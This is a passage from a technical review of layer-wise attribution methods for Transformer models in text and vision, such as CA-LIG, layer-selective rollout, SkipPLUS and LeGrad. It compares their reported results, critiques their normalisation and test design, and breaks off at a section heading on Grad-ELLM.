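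Chefer and colleagues avoid negative entries by setting them to zero before they multiply. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) omits that step. It multiplies each attention weight by its full gradient, positive or negative, and otherwise follows Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign can't be wrong within a layer, though it still can be between layers.

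In their examples, the signed product worked well on photographs of two animals. It marked the animal of the chosen class as support and the other as opposition, with less background noise. On photographs of a single object, it failed to cover the object. They explain that all 1,000 classes then draw on the same region, so the gradient reflects a blend of the 999 other classes and may even point to the background.

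To add evidence for a competing class, Cui and colleagues stitched a picture of a zebra onto each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the signed map and the 2021 rule did about equally well. When they removed the least relevant patches first, the signed map did clearly better, because it ranked the zebra low enough to be removed early, and accuracy at first went up. A signed product can therefore find opposing evidence when the input contains a distinct competing object. A film review with both praise and criticism might be similar, but these tests covered only images.

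They also showed why signed evidence is useful. They explained a contrast between the two class scores for a photograph labeled "kite" that the model classified as a bald eagle. The bird's white head, the most typical feature of a bald eagle, counted as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training images labeled "kite".

Mersha and Kalita also call their maps relevance-conserving, or in one comparison approximately so. By completeness, the IG scores at a layer add up to a change in output, but normalising them discards that total. The product also counts the upper layers more than once, as in the method of Chefer and colleagues. Because $C$ is one table for the whole model, different combinations of layer contributions can produce the same map, as they can with rollout.

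### What the tests measured

Mersha and Kalita applied CA-LIG to film reviews, newsgroup posts, Amharic hate speech and images. For images, they ran insertion and deletion tests on a masked autoencoder, a vision Transformer pretrained to fill in missing patches.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| LRP with its basic rule | 0.448 | 0.437 |
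| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 method | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG outperforms the best competing method by 0.050 on insertion and 0.022 on deletion. Each experiment ran ten times, but the table doesn't show the spread across runs, so the smaller gap is hard to judge.

The source of the gain is also unclear. CA-LIG differs from the 2020 method in using IG instead of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), keeping negative entries and normalising the rows, and the table has no version of CA-LIG restricted to one layer. Chefer and colleagues made that comparison for the 2020 method by measuring how well its maps matched hand-drawn outlines of objects. The overlap was 61.95 per cent with all layers and 59.93 per cent with the last layer alone, so merging added only about two percentage points.

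For text, Mersha and Kalita tested how well the maps agreed with people. They used the Movie Reviews dataset, in which human annotators marked the passages that were their reasons for a positive or negative label. They took the top 5 to 50 per cent of tokens from each map and calculated the F1 score against the marked tokens. CA-LIG scored consistently higher than the baselines, though the paper shows this result only as a plot. Their last-layer-only variant also beat the baselines.

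A high score here means a map agrees with the annotators, but the classifier may have used other words. Chefer and colleagues ran a similar test on the same dataset but used fixed counts of 10 to 80 tokens per review, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Mersha and Kalita compare their method on text with gradient × input, IG, LRP, rollout and attention in the last layer. They discuss the most relevant competitors, AttnLRP, *Contrast-CAT* and the decoder of Hou and Castanon, as related work but don't test against them. Their results therefore don't show whether using every layer beats picking one good layer, which is the choice their method is supposed to make unnecessary.

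The example maps add little evidence. In a newsgroup post about Christianity, "bible" and "christ" get positive scores, while "thief" and "night" get negative ones. Mersha and Kalita take this as a sign that the method correctly gives metaphors less weight. But "a thief in the night" is a New Testament image for the return of Christ, so those words could just as well support the class. They could easily have checked this by removing the words and measuring the change in the class score.

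The signs in other examples are puzzling. In a negative film review, "worst" and "poor acting" get negative scores, although the method defines positive scores as support for the explained class. The scores would make sense if the maps explained the class "positive", but the paper doesn't say that they do.

Mersha and Kalita also criticize ordinary IG for giving too much weight to the CLS token, and say their method is better because it moves this weight to words. But ordinary IG already gives CLS a score of zero if the baseline keeps the CLS embedding, so taking weight off CLS doesn't require a new method.

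### What can peak at a layer?

In a case study, Mersha and Kalita followed a single five-word sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through the 12 layers of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on film reviews. Relevance was low in the first layers, with a small rise at layer 4. It then climbed to a peak at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and was highest at layer 12. Between the early and middle layers, "was" lost relevance, while "absolutely" and "amazing" gained it.

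They interpret these rises as three stages, in which the model first extracts surface features, then works out meaning in context, and finally gathers evidence for a decision. Earlier research on BERT suggests roughly this order. But a curve with 12 points will usually have a few bumps, and one sentence can't show whether the rises occur at the same layers in other texts.

There is a more basic problem. If the scores are normalised within each layer, it isn't obvious what can rise from one layer to the next. Take three layers with scores for the five words, each normalised so that the absolute values add up to one:

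| Scores | Sum of absolute values | Sum | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average size of a score is the same in every row. The largest score rises when the map becomes more concentrated, and the sum falls when some words oppose the class. A peak at layer 12 may only mean that the scores are concentrated on fewer positions there, as they tend to be near the readout in any such classifier. With min-max scaling to [−1, 1], the largest score would be 1 at every layer.

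Leaving out the normalisation wouldn't help much, because layers can't be ranked by their IG totals either. Multiplying by attention gradients can add further differences, but these depend on the scale of the gradients as well as on the evidence in the text.

Mersha and Kalita compared the curve with two other signals. One comes from applying the final classification layer to the hidden states of every layer, and it was also highest at layer 12. This is expected because training fitted the classification layer only to the last layer's hidden states.

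The other signal is the average attention paid to CLS, which stayed fairly stable. The researchers conclude that relevance changes because the hidden states change, and that shifts in attention contribute little. However, attention to CLS measures how much other positions take from CLS. Seeing how CLS collects evidence would require measuring the attention that CLS pays to the words.

Peaks are easier to interpret if the scores of all layers add up to the prediction. IG restarted at each layer lacks this property. With matching baselines, every layer's scores already account for the whole change in output, so adding up 12 layers would count it 12 times. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, instead runs a single path through the hidden states of successive layers at one position of a text generator. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of the chosen token when the final normalisation and output matrix are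 applied directly to $h$. A layer's score is then the change in $f$ since the previous layer on the path:

$$\text{IG}_{l_j}=f(h_{l_j})-f(h_{l_{j-1}}),\qquad \sum_j \text{IG}_{l_j}=f(h_{\text{final}})-f(h_{\text{base}})$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the scores add up exactly. For the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" from the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the path included only layers 12 to 16, so the score for layer 12 covers everything up to that layer. The word "capital" got 0.96 of its probability at layer 12, and "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", got 0.59 at layer 16.

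The drawback is that $f$ skips all the layers above $l$. A layer whose output matters only because later layers use it gets little or no credit, and the scores don't show which input words mattered. Nguyen accepts this to get an exact sum and proposes to test the scores by removing layers, but has so far only outlined the experiment. Because the differences are between logit-lens readings, they also contain that lens's errors at layers where the output matrix decodes badly.

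### What the layer maps cost and what they add

Mersha and Kalita calculate that CA-LIG needs one forward and backward pass per layer for each point on the path, or about 600 passes for 12 layers and 50 points. Starting each pass at the layer being analyzed involves only the layers above it, which reduces the work to the equivalent of about 325 full passes. Ordinary IG with 50 points takes 50 passes. Gradient × activation takes one, which gives the gradients at every layer. Mersha and Kalita recommend CA-LIG for work without time pressure, such as audits and error analysis.

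Layer conductance can produce IG maps of all layers with less compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved that conductance is IG along the path the hidden states actually follow, so the 50 passes of ordinary IG are enough. At each point, one multiplies the gradient at every hidden layer by the change in its hidden states since the previous point, then adds up the products. The totals are the same for every layer, apart from the error of using a finite number of points. CA-LIG follows a different path, so its maps may differ, and nobody appears to have compared the two.

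Because the scores at each layer add up to the same total, comparing neighbouring layers shows how attribution shifts between positions. Suppose the word positions together score 1.2 and CLS scores 0.6 at one layer, and they score 0.5 and 1.3 at the next. Both pairs add up to 1.8, so the layer in between moved a net 0.7 of the attribution from the word positions to CLS. Neither a merged map nor a map of a single layer can show this. The total movement may have been larger, since movements in opposite directions cancel. The scores also refer to positions, so they don't show how much of the 0.7 originally came from "amazing" and how much from the words around it.

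## Which layers give the best maps in vision Transformers?

Attribution that moves between positions is easier to follow in an image than in a sentence, because each position corresponds to a part of the image. In 12-layer vision Transformers, the best maps usually use layers from the second half of the model. Researchers have mostly found this by leaving out early layers and checking whether the map improves. They have rarely tried leaving out late layers, so it is less clear that the layers they keep are the right ones.

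### Checking a map against the object

ViT-B/16, a common 12-layer vision Transformer, divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of patches and adds a class token equivalent to CLS. The scores from any layer can be mapped onto this grid, so we can see whether the map for "polecat" at layer 3, 8 or 12 covers the animal.

Researchers measure how well a map matches an object with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. If a map highlights 40 patches and the object covers 50, with 30 patches in common, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. A common test set is ImageNet-S, which contains ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

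A map with a high IoU isn't necessarily faithful, because a classifier may recognise a polecat partly by the grass around it. Positions in deep layers also mix information from many patches. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence for a class forms through this mixing, so changing the input can measure a patch's importance poorly.

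### Background drift and early noise

In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted a small device to send a server only the most relevant patches of a picture. The device runs DeiT-Tiny (12 layers, 5.7 million parameters), and the server runs DeiT-III-Large (304 million parameters). To decide which patches to send, they looked at the attention from DeiT-Tiny's class token in every layer for a photograph of a polecat. The attention was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the animal in the middle layers, and shifted to parts of the background in the final layers.

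They use this pattern to explain two failures. A map made from last-layer attention inherits the drift, while full rollout gathers the noise of the early layers. Their remedy, layer-selective attention rollout, multiplies only the attention tables from layer $L_s$ to layer $L_e$:

$$R=\tilde A_{L_e}\,\tilde A_{L_e-1}\cdots\tilde A_{L_s},\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l+I$$

For DeiT-Tiny, the range is layers 7 to 12.

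Im and colleagues keep the final layers, even though the drift occurs there, because the last layer directly shapes the class token that the classifier reads. Another possible reason to keep them is context mixing. By the last layer, a background position may hold information about the animal, much as BERT's SEP positions seem to hold information about ordinary words. The class token's attention to that position would then be appropriate, and it would be misleading to label the position "background".

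Multiplying attention matrices across layers can correct which patch a score is assigned to. Suppose that in the last layer the class token puts 0.1 of its attention on an object patch, 0.7 on a background patch and 0.2 on itself. Last-layer attention then gives the object 12.5 per cent of the two patches' combined score. If, one layer earlier, the background position attends only to the object patch and the other two positions attend only to themselves, rollout over both layers gives the object 56 per cent.

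The explanation of the two failures is based on only one photograph in the layer-by-layer plot and three in the comparison of finished maps, though. In those three, full rollout looks good, with most of the score on the main object. Yet earlier work by the same group found that the server was less accurate with patches chosen by full rollout than with patches chosen by last-layer attention, unless the device sent only a few patches. The layer-selective maps cover the object and some of its surroundings, which may be what the server needs.

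To find the range, Im and colleagues fixed the end at layer 12 and varied the start. They used DeiT-Tiny to select the top 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches, and DeiT-III-Large classified the picture from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best in most of the settings they cared about. The same search gave a starting layer of 5 for DeiT-Small and 7 for DeiT-Base, which also have 12 layers. In all three models, the selected range beat both last-layer attention and full rollout. It also beat Chefer and colleagues' 2021 gradient rule on DeiT-Tiny and roughly matched it on the other two, without a backward pass.

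DeiT-Tiny chooses the patches but DeiT-III-Large classifies them, so this test measures how useful the patches are to DeiT-III-Large. DeiT-Tiny may have relied on patches that don't help the larger model. The test is fine for deciding what to transmit, but it is weaker evidence about which layers explain DeiT-Tiny's own decisions.

The gain might also come from using fewer layers, regardless of which ones are dropped. Rollout's half-and-half rule overstates the mixing in text models, and it may do the same in DeiT. Under this rule, the share of a hidden state that passes through residual connections alone is 0.02 per cent after 12 layers and 1.6 per cent after six, so dropping any six layers would reduce the assumed mixing. Dropping six layers at random would test this explanation, but Im and colleagues don't report such a control.

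### Adding up the maps of the second half

Multiplication can also reduce a map to almost nothing, because the product of many small numbers can be close to zero. *SkipPLUS*, by Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, found this when applying methods designed for text to vision models. ALTI's maps were nearly all zeros on a 12-layer ViT-Base and did worse than a random order, but ALTI was competitive on the larger EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT-Base.

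DecompX doesn't multiply separate tables, but its maps of images were noisy when it started from the first layer. Starting it at a later layer made them much better. Because the best starting layer is hard to know in advance, Mehri and colleagues start the method at many layers and add up the maps. Let $f_l$ be the part of the model from layer $l$ upwards, $x_l$ the hidden states that enter it, and $\mathcal A$ any attribution method. With layers numbered from zero,

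$$\text{PLUS}=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\mathcal A(f_l)(x_l),\qquad \text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{l=L/2}^{L-1}\mathcal A(f_l)(x_l)$$

In a 12-layer model, SkipPLUS therefore adds up six maps, one from the input of each layer from the seventh to the twelfth. The last map comes before the final attention block, so the patches can still affect the class token.

Summing the layers' maps gives more influence to layers with larger scores, so with gradient × input, one layer can dominate the sum. DecompX's scores have the same total at every layer, so the layers start with equal influence. Some methods for convolutional networks normalise each layer's map before summing, but Mehri and colleagues reject this for vision Transformers because it would give the noisy early layers as much influence as the later ones.

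The experiments tested ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches and EVA Large with 14-pixel patches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ViT-Base on 2,000 bone X-rays. The deletion and insertion tests left hidden patches out of the input instead of painting them black. The ImageNet maps were also compared with the object outlines in ImageNet-S.

DecompX with SkipPLUS did best on every test except insertion on EVA Large, where a version of gradient × input weighted by attention and summed over all layers did slightly better. It also clearly improved on DecompX alone, but the results appear only on radar charts without exact scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule, previously the strongest method, did poorly on EVA Large and fell behind even Grad-CAM in some comparisons.

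Mehri and colleagues also dropped the starting layers one by one. They always kept the layers up to the last, as Im and colleagues did. The first and middle layers stood out as starting points. Settings that did better on the deletion test tended to do worse on the insertion test, so the best starting layer depends partly on the test.

As with Hou and Castanon's results for text, the noise in the early maps may come from passing scores back through many layers rather than from the early layers themselves. Anyone choosing which map to use can ignore the cause, but the noise alone doesn't show that early layers contain little of interest.

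### A separate prediction from every layer

*LeGrad*, by Bousselham and colleagues, keeps all layers but asks a different question of each. At layer $l$, it averages the hidden states of all positions and applies the model's final classifier to the average, which gives a score $s^l$ for the chosen class. It then takes the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to the attention weights of the same layer, keeps the positive part, and averages over the $h$ heads and over all $n+1$ positions that attend to patch $j$:

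$$E_j^l=\frac{1}{h\,(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A_{ij}^l}\right)^{+},\qquad E_j=\frac1L\sum_l E_j^l$$

The score $s^l$ ignores all layers above $l$. A LeGrad map at layer 6 therefore explains a prediction that the model never makes, and the map is only as good as the final classifier is when applied to layer 6. The logit lens uses the same shortcut for language models. Even at the last layer, the score can differ from the model's actual output, because it uses the average of all positions, while many of these models use only the class token.

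The gradient has a simple form if one leaves out the feed-forward network. Let $v_j$ be the vector that a head would pass on from patch $j$, and $w_c$ the classifier's weights for class $c$. Then

$$\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A_{ij}^l}=\frac{w_c\cdot v_j}{n+1}$$

The attention weight has dropped out, so a patch scores highly if its content points towards the class, whether or not any position attends to it. Suppose patch A has $w_c\cdot v_A=0.8$ and receives attention of 0.01, while patch B has $w_c\cdot v_B=0.1$ and receives attention of 0.5. LeGrad scores A eight times as high as B, although B contributes about six times as much as A to the output of that head.

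Some patches, often in the background, receive a lot of attention but contain little information about the class. Bousselham and colleagues found that the gradients for these patches are close to zero, so the patches mostly disappear from the map. This helps explain why LeGrad handles background drift well.

The main tests used ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. The table compares LeGrad with four familiar methods and with TextSpan, which scores patches by their similarity to a text description. Average precision measures how well a map ranks object pixels above the rest. The last two columns give the area under the curve of accuracy as pixels are removed. All figures are percentages.

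| Map | IoU | Average precision | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 40.6 | 74.5 | 44.4 | 23.0 |
| Last-layer attention | 43.8 | 76.1 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 70.3 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 rule | 47.5 | 78.3 | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 14.3 |
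| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 52.3 | 14.0 |

LeGrad beats TextSpan by 18 points on IoU but by only one point on average precision, and the two are nearly tied on both removal tests. IoU requires a cutoff between highlighted and ignored pixels, which Bousselham and colleagues set at half the map's range. With this cutoff, a map with a few very bright patches highlights almost nothing else, even if it ranks the other patches well. LeGrad's large lead on IoU therefore probably depends as much on how it spreads its scores as on where it puts them. The same cutoff applies to OpenImages V7, a more varied collection of photographs, where LeGrad scored 48.4 and the next best method 9.4.

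The ablations are more useful for choosing layers. Bousselham and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only the last layer's features, on a 24-layer and a 32-layer model:

| | ViT-L/14, least relevant first | ViT-L/14, most relevant first | ViT-H/14, least relevant first | ViT-H/14, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's features | 49.3 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 19.5 |
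| All layers | 54.5 | 15.2 | 61.7 | 18.3 |

Using all layers gives better results in both models. Bousselham and colleagues also varied the number of layers. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, ViT-B/16 did best with fewer layers, while the two larger models improved with more. On OpenImages, every model improved with more layers until the gains levelled off. They conclude that larger models build the class token across more layers. The first table does not fully fit this conclusion, since the 32-layer model gained less from the extra layers than the 24-layer one.

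Merging layers did much less for Grad-CAM. After a search, Bousselham and colleagues found that Grad-CAM worked best at layer 8 of ViT-B/16. Averaging its maps over all layers raised the OpenImages score from 8.7 to 9.5 and changed the two removal scores by 0.3 points or less. They attribute this to activations having different ranges at different layers. For this method, one well-chosen layer was about as good as all of them. Mersha and Kalita's image tests of CA-LIG don't compare a single well-chosen layer with all layers.

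### Do training and class change the best layer?

In LeGrad, the layers that mattered most differed among three models with the same ViT-L/14 design but different training data. Bousselham and colleagues averaged each layer's gradient inside the object's outline, using photographs from PascalVOC. The average was largest in the last layer for the OpenAI model and the model trained on the Laion400M dataset, but in the next-to-last layer for MetaCLIP. The middle layers mattered more in the Laion400M model than in the other two.

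The strongest layers also depended on the class. For most classes they were near the end, but "person" drew more on the middle layers in every model. Bousselham and colleagues suspect that people are so common in the training pictures that the models recognise them in earlier layers. They haven't tested this, for example by checking whether other common classes show the same pattern.

The ranking here is based on gradient size, so a layer with large gradients everywhere would rank high even if its map didn't separate the object from the background. Dividing the average gradient size inside the object's outline by the average outside it would be a better test. The differences between classes within one model are more convincing, because the model's overall gradient scale is the same for every class.

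### Letting a faithfulness test choose the layers

If the best cutoff varies, one could measure it for each model. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, propose to do this with a set of validation images. Their method starts from the same positive products of attention weights and gradients as Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule. It gives more weight to heads with larger gradients, then adds up the maps from layer $m$ to the last layer. The starting layer is the one with the best faithfulness score, such as the area under the insertion or deletion curve:

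$$m^*=\arg\max_m\ \text{faithfulness}\Big(\sum_{l=m}^{L}\text{map}_l\Big)$$

This procedure is sensible because it uses separate images for choosing the layers and testing the result. But the paper doesn't give the value of $m^*$ for any dataset. It also doesn't compare the chosen layers with the fixed midpoint of SkipPLUS, with all layers or with the last layer alone, so readers can't tell whether the search helped.

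Ali, Raza and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on five collections of flowers, pets, dogs, everyday objects and indoor scenes. Their main measure is the correlation between pixels' scores and the change in output when those pixels are removed, where 1 would be perfect. FocusViT scored 0.156 on the everyday objects and between 0.034 and 0.064 on the other four. It beat Grad-CAM, rollout and the other methods on every dataset, but all these correlations are close to zero. On flowers, it scored 0.0350 and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.0323.

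Two details make the results harder to interpret. The formula uses the gradient of the loss, and the loss rises when the prediction gets worse, so keeping the positive part would, taken literally, keep evidence against the class. The text, however, describes sensitivity to the class score. Ali, Raza and colleagues also count a low sparseness score as good, even though they define sparseness as how concentrated a map is. By that definition, FocusViT's low scores would mean that its maps are more spread out than the others.

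### Which layers do the studies keep?

| Method | Models | Layers kept | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipPLUS | ViT-Base (12 layers), EVA Large (24) | Second half | Fixed rule, after trying other starting layers |
| LeGrad | ViT-B/16 up to ViT-bigG/14 | All | Fixed rule |
| FocusViT | ViT-B/16 (12) | From $m^*$ to the last | Faithfulness on validation images |
| Layer-selective rollout | DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base (12) | 7–12 | Accuracy of a larger model on the chosen patches |
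| Layer-selective rollout | DeiT-Small (12) | 5–12 | The same |

SkipPLUS and layer-selective rollout use the same half of a 12-layer model, although SkipPLUS adds maps and rollout multiplies tables. This is consistent with LeGrad's results, where ViT-B/16 did best with fewer layers in one test, and with Chefer and colleagues' 2020 experiment, where a single layer near the input did far worse than the last layer.

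The agreement is weaker for larger models. SkipPLUS drops the first 12 of EVA Large's 24 layers, whereas LeGrad improves on 24- and 32-layer models as it includes more layers. Both results can be right because the methods are so different. LeGrad computes each early map from a prediction made at that layer, without a long backward pass, so these maps may not contain the errors that SkipPLUS avoids. The three DeiT models don't resolve this, because they differ in width but not in number of layers.

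Every range in the table includes the last layer, but none of the studies shows that including it improves the maps. Im and colleagues fixed the end of the range before they searched for the start, and SkipPLUS and FocusViT vary only the start. A range such as 5 to 10 might avoid the background drift altogether. None of the four studies reports results for a random subset of layers either, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing particular layers and how much from using fewer.

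### Plain ViT against Swin

These rules assume a plain vision Transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other and all layers share one grid. In the Swin Transformer, patches attend only to others in the same small window, and the model merges neighbouring patches between its four stages, so the grid gets coarser with depth. Swin also has no class token, and its classifier averages all locations of the final stage, as many convolutional networks do. This makes Grad-CAM possible at the final stage, but rollout has no class token to trace back from.

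Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafer maps. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and final-stage Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks. They then repeated the test on MVTec AD, a set of industrial product photographs with outlined defects. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, and the IoU with the outlined defects.

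| Model and method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | MVTec AD, deletion | MVTec AD, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

On the wafers, with removed pixels set to zero, rollout on ViT-Tiny did much better than Grad-CAM on the other models. To check whether the models caused the gap, Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four models. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and scores each region by how confident the model stays when that region is visible. The deletion areas then fell to between 0.091 and 0.130, so most of the gap came from the explanation methods. Further tests on ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM and with last-layer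 attention suggested that rollout did better both because it uses attention directly and because it combines several layers.

Swin behaved more like the convolutional networks than like ViT-Tiny. On MVTec AD, Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin and both convolutional networks, while RISE beat rollout on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues conclude that how a model reads out its answer matters more for choosing a method than whether it is a Transformer. The MVTec AD figures come from one training run per model and 200 images, and other explanations are possible because of how the methods were paired with models.

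Jia and colleagues used only Swin's final stage for Grad-CAM, and an earlier stage might have given a better Grad-CAM map for the wafers. A wafer map has 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin's final stage reduces it to a 2 by 2 grid, so the Grad-CAM map has only four cells. The stage before has a 4 by 4 grid, and the one before that has an 8 by 8 grid. On the larger MVTec AD pictures, where the final stage has an 8 by 8 grid, Swin did better than ViT-Tiny.

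The ranking also depended on the test. When they blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 replaced ViT-Tiny in first place. On MVTec AD, rollout on ViT-Tiny matched the outlined defects best of all four but had the worst deletion score, meaning it did worst at finding the pixels the model relied on.

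## What do per-layer scores show in models that generate text?

In models that generate text, per-layer scores mainly show information moving to the last position as depth increases. Much of this pattern follows from how these models read out their predictions, so it appears with almost any text. Researchers have also used layer scores to find where a model collects information from the examples in a prompt and to trace some wrong answers. They have examined layers separately only in models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

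### A new decision for every token

A classifier makes one decision per text, while a generator makes one for every token it writes. For a model with 32 layers, that means 33 saliency maps per token, including one for the embeddings, and 6,600 for a 200-token answer. Explaining the answer requires choosing a token as well as a layer, and two tokens in the same answer may depend on different parts of the prompt.

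The readout position also moves with each new token, and the previous one becomes ordinary context, whereas a vision Transformer's class token stays in the same position through every layer. Because each token in a generator can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, information can only move towards the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

### Where a model collects its examples

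Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used attention and gradients to separate the work of shallow and deep layers. They studied in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples. It might show one review followed by "Positive" and another followed by "Negative", then a third review for the model to label. Their score for layer $l$ is

$$I_l=\Big|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\Big|$$

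where $A_{h,l}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ and $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the label. The entry $I_l(i,j)$ estimates how much the information that passes from token $j$ to token $i$ in that layer matters for the answer.

Wang and colleagues averaged these entries over three groups of token pairs: from the example texts to the label words, from the label words to the last position, and all other pairs. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the flow from the example texts to the label words was strong in the shallow layers and then faded. In the deep layers, the flow from the label words to the last position dominated. They conclude that information about each example first collects in its label word and then moves from there to the last position.

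Part of this result is guaranteed, because the flow into the label words must be zero in the last layer. Attention at a label word in that layer can change only the word's final hidden state, which is not used to predict the answer. The comparison with other pairs has a similar problem. A prompt of 60 tokens has 1,770 pairs, and in the last layer only the 59 that end at the last position can have a score above zero. Even if every token contributed equally to the last position, the average score for the label words would be about 30 times the average for the remaining pairs, because nearly all of those are zero.

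The blocking experiment is better evidence. Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to earlier text in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, even though the label words could still collect information in all the later layers. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen other words had little effect, so the label words have a special role. Blocking the last five layers also had little effect, but this was partly expected, because information that reaches a label word so late has few layers left to reach the last position.

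They also checked whether the last position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score approached 0.8 in the deep layers. Replacing the examples with the stored hidden states of their label words sped up the models by a factor of 1.8 with a small loss of performance, which also suggests that much of the examples' useful information had moved into those states.

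### Ten-word windows

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who followed particular words, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, by Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, averages over words to find how much each layer relies on each position. It uses layer conductance, which divides the input's Integrated Gradients attribution among the hidden states it passes through. The output being explained is the next token's logit, and the baseline is all-zero embeddings.

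The method has four steps:

1. Slide a window of ten words through a text, one word at a time, and let the model predict what comes after each window.
2. Compute the conductance of every position at every layer and divide by the layer's total, so that each layer's scores add up to one.
3. Add up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.
4. Average over all windows, leaving out words near the ends of the text that don't appear in all ten positions.

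Each word passes through every position, so the averages can't reflect where words usually appear, such as "the" at the start of a sentence. Each layer then has a profile of ten numbers.

Rahimi and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, each 310 to 957 words long, and a version of one story with its words in random order. For each layer, the profiles from different texts, including the scrambled story, had an average correlation above 0.99.

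The last two words of the window held 30 to 40 per cent of the score in early layers, compared with 20 per cent if all ten words had counted equally. Their share rose steadily with depth in all four models, and in the final layer the word just before the prediction had nearly all of the score. The first two words held more than 25 per cent in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but much less in Phi-2. In GPT-Neo, their share rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because the model's layers alternate between attending to nearby words and attending to the whole text.

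A window of 50 words gave the same main results on the two stories and the scrambled text, but with a deeper dip in the middle. That check did not include Llama.

### How much of the profile is built in?

The rise ends where it does because of the model's design. The model computes its prediction only from the last layer's output at the position of the preceding word, so the gradient of that output is zero at every other position. Any generator that reads out its prediction this way, even an untrained one, would give the same final profile.

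The rise could come entirely from context mixing, although Rahimi and colleagues describe it as a growing bias towards recent words. Suppose the fourth word of a window completely determines the prediction, and layer 5 copies its information to the last position. The entire score then moves from the fourth position to the last. The share of the last two positions rises from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the fourth word matters exactly as much as before. The early-layer figure of 30 to 40 per cent is a better estimate of how much more the recent words themselves count.

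This also explains why their result doesn't contradict the theory of position bias by Wu and colleagues, in which the first token comes to dominate as layers are added. That theory describes which tokens contribute to the hidden states, while conductance at a deep layer shows which hidden states the output depends on. The last hidden state can itself depend heavily on the first token.

The correlations above 0.99 are weaker evidence of similar profiles in deep layers than in early ones. Suppose the last word gets 80 per cent of the total score in each of two ten-word texts. In one text, the first word gets 8 per cent and the other eight words get 1.5 per cent each. In the other text, the fifth word gets the 8 per cent. The first word's share differs by a factor of about five, but the correlation is 0.992 because both profiles have the same large peak. Early profiles are flatter, so a correlation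 that high means they have nearly the same shape.

Rahimi and colleagues also take the agreement between ordered and scrambled text as a sign that the pattern doesn't depend on the attribution method. Scrambling can't test that, because a distortion caused by conductance, such as one from its baseline of zero embeddings, would appear in both kinds of text.

The profile may depend on more than position. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their score in recent positions than nouns and verbs did. Nouns and verbs had a larger share in the first two positions. Both differences appeared in all four models and shrank to zero at the final layer. With 50-word windows, they were significant only in early layers.

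The average profile is a useful reference for reading a single map. If the last word has 70 per cent of the score at layer 20 and the average there is also 70 per cent, that score is not very informative about the text. A score of 8 per cent for a word six places back is more informative if that position usually gets 2 per cent. But the profiles are averages over hundreds of windows, so they don't show how much a single map normally varies.

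### Grad-ELLM combines a chosen number of layers

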